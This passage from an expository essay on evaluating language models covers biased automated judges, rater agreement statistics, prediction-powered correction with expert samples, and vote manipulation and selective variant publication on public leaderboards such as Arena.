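Automated judges do not all err in the same direction, so no single correction suits them all. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five judges scored assessments of merchants' risk 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment experts did. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's scores averaged 3.12 out of 5, against 3.91 for the human rater. The gap was 0.40 points on the 90 outputs that the judge rated highly, which implies a gap of about 1.18 on the other 90. Some of that difference arises because the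 outputs were grouped by the judge's own scores, so those it underrated by chance tended to fall in the low group. Even so, adding the average gap of 0.79 to every score would overcorrect the outputs that the judge rated highly.

Leniency can vary with the task too. The judge in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) scored documents 4.2 points above the human average on one task and 5.5 points above it on another.

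Converting scores to the same range doesn't make raters use that range in the same way. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) stretched a judge's scores from a 0–1 scale to the 1–5 scale that people had used, and the two sets of scores still differed by 0.91 points on average. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.60, which could easily be chance with only five models. That correlation may also be too high, because the combined judge score left out the measures that ran opposite to the human ratings. Dropping a measure after seeing that it disagrees with people is the same as giving it a weight of zero in hindsight.

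Some organisers adjudicate large disagreements instead of averaging them. For example, if two experts score a response 3 and 9, a third can check whether one of them missed a dangerous dose. The organiser needs to decide in advance how large a gap triggers this review, such as three points, and hide which model wrote the response from the third expert too.

The adjudicator should also give a rating before seeing anyone else's. In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored every statement, and then an expert panel that could see their scores set the final ones. The panel could correct the models' mistakes, but the models' scores may also have influenced the panel. Agreement between the final scores and the models' scores would therefore be poor evidence that the models were right.

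### What averaging cures

Averaging reduces errors that differ from rater to rater. If one expert scores a response too high because of tiredness and another too low because of a misreading, their errors partly cancel. Errors that raters have in common cancel less. Suppose each of k raters has an error with variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

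σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With independent errors (r = 0), this is σ²/k. In general, the average is as precise as one from this many independent raters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four raters with r = 0.5 count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent raters. Adding more raters helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Automated judges' errors can be even more correlated. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six small language models used as judges, and 0.71 for a stronger group of three. By the formula, both groups are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, so the three extra judges added nothing.

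Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias that every rater shares, and the formula doesn't include it. If all four raters add a point for length, their average is a point too high, and it would be just as far off with four hundred such raters. When only one of four raters is biased, averaging divides the bias by four, so a judge that overrates one family of models by 1 point adds 0.25 to that family's equal-weight mean. In Morabito and colleagues' data, GPT-5 scored GPT-assisted work 0.33 points higher than the human raters did, and Claude-assisted work 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.17 would add only about 0.04 to GPT's lead in a mean of three people and the judge.

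Agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they share. *SecRespond* (2026), a cybersecurity test, averages the scores of judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and acknowledges that the result is reliable only if the judges share no bias. The three judges were consistent, and none noticeably favoured its own family. A more informative check came from a security expert, who graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores. The expert and the judges were within a point of each other on 98% of 60 checkpoints.

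The merchant study shows how comparing a judge with other judges can mislead. Judges that scored their own model's work more harshly than the other judges did looked too strict, but they were the closest to the experts, and the other judges were all too lenient.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two raters can be partly due to chance, as in the physicians' survey, especially when one verdict is common. Suppose two experts judge 100 pairs, each picks model A 80 times, and they agree on 74 pairs. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

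kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with numerical scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between ratings of the same response, and expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data.

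Suppose two experts give one response 4 and 5, and another 8 and 9. The observed disagreement is 1, the expected disagreement is 11.3, and alpha is 0.91. If they instead give the first response 6 and 7, and the second 7 and 8, they still differ by one point each time, but the expected disagreement is only 1.33 and alpha falls to 0.25. Alpha is lower because the responses are more alike, which makes a one-point difference matter more, even though the experts are just as careful.

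Comparing agreement across studies is risky because agreement depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* scores each answer by the mean of three physicians' ratings. The physicians agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.852 (roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers). But the models' average scores ranged widely, from 2.64 for a small DeepSeek model to 4.77 for GPT-4. Physicians comparing two frontier models would probably agree less, even if they were equally careful.

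Low agreement between experts can come from noise or from a real difference in standards. To tell which, an organiser can ask each expert to rate some responses again a few weeks later. If experts contradict their own earlier ratings, the ratings are noisy, and averaging over more experts helps. If they repeat their ratings but still differ from each other, they have stable views. For example, emergency doctors may want a short answer, while specialists want every exception. If half the panel gives a response 5 and the other half gives it 9, the mean of 7 matches neither group's rating, and the organiser should report the groups separately.

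Averaging experts can also make an automated judge look better than a human. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (Selak, Krechel and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 30 answers about factory simulations, and their ratings correlated at 0.81. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the experts' average. Selak and colleagues attribute the higher figure to averaging, which reduces the noise in the experts' ratings. That explains about half of the gap, since a third expert of equal quality should correlate at about 0.85 with the same average. The rest could be luck, especially since GPT-4.1 was the best of four judges on only 30 answers.

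### What a single label leaves out

Many studies combine several experts' ratings into one "correct" label for each item, usually by majority vote, and then pick the automated judge that matches those labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can select the wrong judge, because a rater may consider several labels reasonable but have to choose one.

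Suppose ten people say whether a comment is toxic. Four say yes and six say no, so the majority label is "not toxic". But three of the six would also have accepted "toxic", depending on how they read the instructions. Seven of the ten therefore consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, and a moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should remove this comment. No later analysis can recover that information from the yes and no votes alone.

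Guerdan and colleagues compared eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet best matched the labels people gave when they had to pick one answer. Mistral Small ranked seventh by that measure, but it best matched people's keep-or-remove decisions when all their reasonable answers counted. Claude was 30% worse at matching those decisions. The rankings differed because judges and people settle doubtful cases differently when they must pick one answer.

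The "true" ranking in these experiments depends on an assumption about how often people would have accepted another answer. The existing human data contained only single choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values. At low values, some of the ordinary measures did nearly as well as theirs.

Their remedies take fairly little work. An organiser can add a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions, or ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. If single-choice ratings already exist, the organiser can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. Without any new ratings, comparing the judge with the full split of human votes, such as 60 to 40, is usually better than comparing it with the majority label.

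### Learning whom to trust

An analyst can learn the weights from responses that people have already scored instead of choosing them by hand. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to set new weights for every response. Its input is the probability that each judge assigns to each possible score, so it can distinguish a judge that puts most of its probability on a 4 from one that spreads it across 3, 4 and 5.

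Across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, the learned weights raised the average rank correlation with human scores to 0.383, from 0.304 with equal weights. The best single judge for each combination averaged 0.341, and the learned weights' advantage over it could be due to chance. On an expanded set of 16 combinations, that advantage was similar, at 0.039, and statistically clearer. This comparison is demanding because nobody would know the best judge in advance. But a simpler method, with fixed weights that reduce the influence of judges with large or overlapping errors, came close enough to the learned weights that chance could explain the difference.

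Adding a good judge to a pool can make the combined score worse. On one translation task, a specialised metric called COMET had a correlation of 0.433 with human scores by itself. When Liu and colleagues added it to a pool of three language models, the pool's correlation fell from 0.247 to 0.162. They recommend using human-scored examples to decide whether to pool judges at all.

Other methods learn weights without human scores. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates the models' quality and the judges' reliability together. Among its top six models, the weighting only swaps third and fourth place, and the uncertainty about those two models is much larger than the gap between them. Such a method can identify an erratic judge, but if most judges have the same bias, it rates those judges as reliable.

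*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit is fundamental. Suppose a judge marks answers as good or bad, does better than chance, and makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. With enough data, it will rank the models correctly even if it is often wrong, because a model that gives more good answers will get more good marks. This guarantee doesn't hold when there are three or more score levels.

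For example, suppose a judge gives all of model A's answers a 2, and gives model B a 1 on 40% of its answers and a 3 on 60%. If the judge is accurate, B is better, with an average of 2.2 against 2.0. But if the judge gives a 3 to 30% of the answers that deserve a 1, because they sound confident, then 57% of B's answers deserve a 1 and 43% deserve a 3, for a true average of about 1.86. The judge's scores are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which model is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding or averaging judges doesn't remove the problem in general. In their experiments, rankings based only on judges held up under different assumptions on some benchmarks, such as GPQA, but not on others, such as Omni-MATH.

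### Using experts to correct the judge

A few expert ratings can solve this problem if the analyst uses them to measure the judge's error. For any set of items, it is true by definition that

experts' average = judge's average + average of (expert − judge)

The judge can rate every item, so the analyst knows the first term on the right. Calculating the second term exactly would require experts to rate every item, but the analyst can estimate it by having them rate a random sample. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

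Suppose a judge prefers model A in 62% of 2,000 pairs. Experts rate a random 200 of those pairs and prefer A in 50%, while the judge prefers A in 58% of the same 200. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is

0.62 + (0.50 − 0.58) = 0.54

The judge's score for A was lower in the shared sample (0.58) than overall (0.62), which suggests that the sample happened to be unfavourable to A. The estimate is therefore the experts' 0.50 plus the 0.04 difference.

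The correction can also use only part of the judge's information:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on shared items)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the experts' verdicts. The analyst chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. Suppose the judge and the experts disagreed on 40 of the 200 shared pairs, and the judge favoured A in 28 of them and B in 12. The standard error is 3.5 points with the experts' verdicts alone and about 3.2 points with λ = 1. The best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.52 with a standard error of 2.9 points. Without a judge, it would take about 300 expert verdicts to be as precise.

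With the judge alone, the 95% interval would be 60% to 64%, and we would confidently conclude that A wins. The corrected estimate is 52%, with an interval of about 47% to 58%, so these data don't show which model is better.

The method depends above all on choosing the shared items at random. If the organiser sends experts only the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself, the judge's error on those difficult pairs may differ from its error on the rest. The organiser can choose some pairs more often than others, but must then record each pair's probability of being chosen and weight the ratings accordingly. The judge's model and prompt must also stay the same throughout, and nobody should tune them on the shared items, because the judge would then look more accurate on those items than on the rest.

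The experts define what counts as correct, so they have to be unbiased. If they recognise model A's style and favour it, correcting the judge's result to match their ratings adds that bias to the result. They need the same blinding as in a study without a judge, and they shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.

### How many expert ratings are needed

When the judge has rated many more items than the experts, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and one expert's verdict on the same item. The table shows how many expert verdicts it takes to estimate a win rate near 50% to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

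| Correlation between judge and expert | Share of expert verdicts still needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 384 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 350 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 246 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 138 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 73 |

Disagreement among the experts limits how many expert verdicts a judge can save. If two experts' verdicts have a correlation of 0.4, even a judge that predicted the average expert verdict perfectly would correlate with any one expert at only √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and would save 40% of the verdicts. If GDPval's comparisons had two equally common verdicts, the experts' 71% agreement with each other would correspond to a correlation of 0.42. The automated grader's 66% agreement with the experts would correspond to 0.32, so using it in this way would save only about 10% of the expert verdicts.

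*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports similar gains in estimating how many of a product search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human annotations, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human annotations alone. The judging cost $946, which is a lot to replace 18 annotations, but 3,000 queries would have done almost as well because the benefit levelled off at about 100 judged queries per human annotation.

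In a live search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements from an automated judge to rank three versions, and a later test on customers confirmed the order. The judge alone couldn't separate the versions because it overrated all of them. This was a small test, with only three versions of one product, and ranking many systems of similar quality needs far more labels.

### Correcting a whole ranking

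Voting sites often choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes. If a site keeps comparing the leaders with each other, the uneven numbers of votes can distort the Bradley-Terry scores used to rank the models.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this case. It weights each vote by 1 divided by the probability of choosing that pair, so a vote on a pair that had a 5% chance of being chosen counts 20 times. It also allows a different λ for each pair of models, since a judge may be accurate on some pairs and biased on others.

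The method, called PP-Rank, was tested on ten models with 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had rated. The table compares its results with those from the votes alone.

| Result | Votes only | Votes and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the strength scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of the intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Trials that recovered the exact ranking | 28.6% | 35.7% |
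| Trials that correctly certified the best model | 52% | 74% |

The last row comes from a separate test that concentrated votes on models that might still be the best. The 36% drop in squared error is roughly what you would get by collecting 15,600 votes instead of 10,000. Another AI model supplied the "human" votes, so a test with real people might show a larger or smaller gain.

Intervals based only on the judge should have contained the true difference between two models 90% of the time, but for at least one pair they essentially never did. An earlier version of prediction-powered inference, which ignores how the site chose the pairs, failed as badly when the site concentrated on the leaders, but worked fairly well when the site chose pairs almost evenly.

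A good judge can also let a site show expensive models less often. In a second simulation, this cut costs by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one, at about the same precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that if the share of human votes on a pair falls towards zero, estimates no longer improve at the usual rate, because people's preferences are partly unpredictable.

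PP-Rank needs human votes on every model. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to place a new model on the human scale before people have voted on it. They use older models, which have both human and judge votes, to estimate how strongly each judge responds to differences people care about and how much it favours features of the response itself. They then use those estimates to interpret the judges' votes on the new model.

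They tested this on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, by treating each in turn as new. The data included 23,284 human votes and about 188,000 verdicts from automated judges. The method's estimate of a model's place in the human ranking was off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative. Its 95% intervals were half as wide as those of a method that treats human and judge votes as interchangeable, but they contained the human-based score for only 14 of the 20 models. Some of the misses occurred because that score is an estimate, but the intervals may still be too narrow.

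More judge votes can't remove all the uncertainty. If every gap between models on the human scale were twice as large and every judge were half as sensitive to it, the judges' votes would look the same. Only human votes can show how large the gaps are, although judges can still help establish whether a new model is level with an old one.

The method also assumes that judges treat the new model as they treated the older ones, once the measured features of its responses are taken into account. A developer could break that assumption by training a model to score well with those judges. The problem would show up in human votes on the new model, but not in the judges' votes.

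## Public voting sites, where voters and developers have a stake

Human votes are a useful check on automated judges only if they reflect what people think of the responses. A public voting site has less control over this than someone who recruits a panel. Feng and colleagues invited each physician and supplied the questions, whereas visitors to Arena write their own prompts and choose when to vote. They can vote as many times as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A visitor may also work for, invest in or admire one of the companies being judged.

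In the blind step, described in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. After the visitor votes, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next comparison. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and neither do votes from a separate mode where visitors pick the models.

Sometimes a model names itself in its answer, as Grok did in GDPval. Arena discards votes on such answers because the voter was no longer blind, and it began applying this filter more consistently in January 2026. The filter can't remove votes from people who recognise a model by its style.

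### When voters want a model to win

Someone who uses their employer's model all day may recognise its answers and sincerely prefer them. Deliberate manipulation could do more damage, because a few people can vote many times for the same model.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well anonymity protects against vote manipulation. Using simple text statistics, such as how often each word appears in a response, they could determine whether a particular model had written it. They were right over 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then simulated dishonest voting on an offline copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million real votes, and found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the order of the leading models.

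Software picks the models, so most pairs wouldn't include the one a dishonest voter cared about. A thousand useful votes could therefore require tens of thousands of prompts, and the site could look for activity on that scale. The site said in a note in the paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

The site already had bot detection, limits on each visitor's activity and checks for malicious users. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, it worked with them to add further defences, including logins and a stronger test to tell people from software. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. However, people may ask different questions once they have to log in, and the filter could remove votes from some honest people with unusual tastes.

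The defences make manipulation harder, but they don't make it harder to recognise which model wrote a response. Anonymity doesn't seem to have improved by 2026. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) reports that a trained detector could identify newer models more accurately than simple text statistics could. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that rankings based on votes can still be manipulated, although its main results assume that voters can identify the models.

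Careless votes are a different problem from dishonest ones. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones, and two of the three models they examined moved five places in a ranking of 64. Random votes don't favour any particular model, and they change win rates only slightly. A model that would otherwise win 60% of its comparisons wins 59% if a tenth of the votes are coin flips. The five-place moves probably reflect how few votes these models had, since the three together appeared in less than 10% of the data. Collecting more votes would reduce that noise, whereas dishonest votes all push in the same direction.

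### Testing many variants and publishing one

Developers can influence a ranking without voting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site under codenames. The companies saw the scores privately and could withdraw any version, so the public saw only the score of the model they released.

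Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found no private variants from academic labs. The counts are approximate, because the team relied on the anonymous models' responses about who had made them. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site, as the paper acknowledges.

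Blinding the voters can't solve this problem, because the bias arises after they vote, when the developer looks at several scores and chooses which one to publish. The published score could be too high even if every voter were honest and had no idea which company wrote either response. Medicine has the same problem when a company runs several trials of a drug and publishes only the most favourable one.

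A small example shows how this works. Suppose a developer has two equally good variants with a true score of 1,200. By chance, each variant's measured score is either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. A single test gives 1,200 on average. If the developer tests both and publishes the higher score, the result is 1,210 in three cases out of four:

(3 × 1,210 + 1,190) / 4 = 1,205

The published score is five points too high on average, although neither variant is better than the other. The table shows how many points too high the best score would be on average if the example had more variants, assuming that the measured scores are normally distributed around the same true score.

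| Equal variants tested | Standard error of 10 points | Standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, so going from 27 variants to 50 adds little. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant halves the standard error and therefore the inflation.

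Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them. The site, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. They do overlap, at about 20 points either way. With margins that wide, two equal models would differ by about 11 points on average, so the 17-point gap is ordinary luck. But a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from that luck.

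### How large the advantage is

LMArena estimated that testing 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes, would raise the best score by only about 11 points. The table gives almost the same figure, because the standard error after 3,000 votes is about 5 points if a third of them are ties. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about them, reporting about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

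For the best of 20 variants to show even the smaller gain, 50 points above average, the measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, roughly five times what chance would produce after 3,000 votes. Most of that gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena makes this point in *Feedback on Figure 7* and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

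Differences between variants can be real. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release based on Cohere's own tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If voters really prefer the first version and Cohere releases it, users get a model people like better, and its higher score is mostly deserved.

This defence works only if the developer releases the variant it tested. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the site was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The site then added the publicly available version to the ranking. Even when the developer releases the variant it tested, the one Arena's voters like best may not be the best one for a hospital or a law firm.

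Private tests also give developers data, because a company that runs its own model receives the prompts that visitors send to it. To estimate how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an automated judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain in human votes. The experiment does suggest that a model can get better at the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write without becoming more knowledgeable.

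### What the site changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy, and LMArena replied that the rules had been public since March 2024. Both have a point, because the policy LMSYS (2024) published allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw, but didn't mention testing many variants at once. A reader could have known about private tests without suspecting that one company might run 27.

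The 2025 revision, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, made explicit that every developer could test several variants, as capacity allowed. It also promised to list retired models publicly and release all the votes behind the ranking. Since September 2025, a model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers who wanted a score published shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical.

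Collecting new votes is a good way to correct a score inflated by luck. If a developer picks a variant whose score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the variant then gets another 3,000, the new votes will centre on its true score and the combined score will be only about 5 points too high. Counting only the new votes would remove the inflation immediately. The tag warns readers in the meantime, though the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

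Arena didn't adopt the main recommendations of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, private results and withdrawal.

Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much selection has inflated a score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants a developer would need to have tested for luck to plausibly explain a published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are. When similar variants answer the same fixed questions, they tend to be lucky on the same ones, so 27 variants give a developer only as many chances at a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones. Variants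 on Arena face different prompts and voters, so their luck is probably closer to independent.

### What a recruited panel escapes

A recruited panel avoids most of the problems of letting anyone vote. The organiser knows who the raters are, can exclude people with a financial interest, and limits how many responses each person judges. Raters also can't write their own prompts to find out which model they are judging. However, Huang and colleagues point out that known raters working on set tasks may tell us less about how people use AI in everyday life.

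Careful raters still disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four committed computer science students, gave them unlimited time, and had them compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement on five aspects of the answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Disagreement on such questions is therefore a poor sign of carelessness. The repeat ratings described earlier can help a panel's organiser detect careless raters, but they are hard to get from anonymous visitors.

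Raters on a panel can still recognise models or prefer a certain style. Even if they have no stake in the result, the organiser may, as OpenEvidence did. Arena also has a stake, since it sells evaluations to AI companies.

Using a panel also leaves developers free to choose which results to publish. A company could pay for five panels and announce only the best result, or have one panel test 27 variants and report only the winner. To prevent this, the organiser can name the version being tested in advance and commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. The developer can still use private tests to decide which variant to enter, and this won't inflate the result as long as the panel's ratings are new.

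Luck can inflate the top score even if every developer enters only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks that involves no voters. The top two of 173 models each scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. In 2025, the typical new record on that test beat the old one by only 0.8 points. A panel that compares dozens of similar models would have the same problem. With four systems, as in the physicians' survey, the winner's score would be too high by about one standard error at most, which is far too little to explain OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy.
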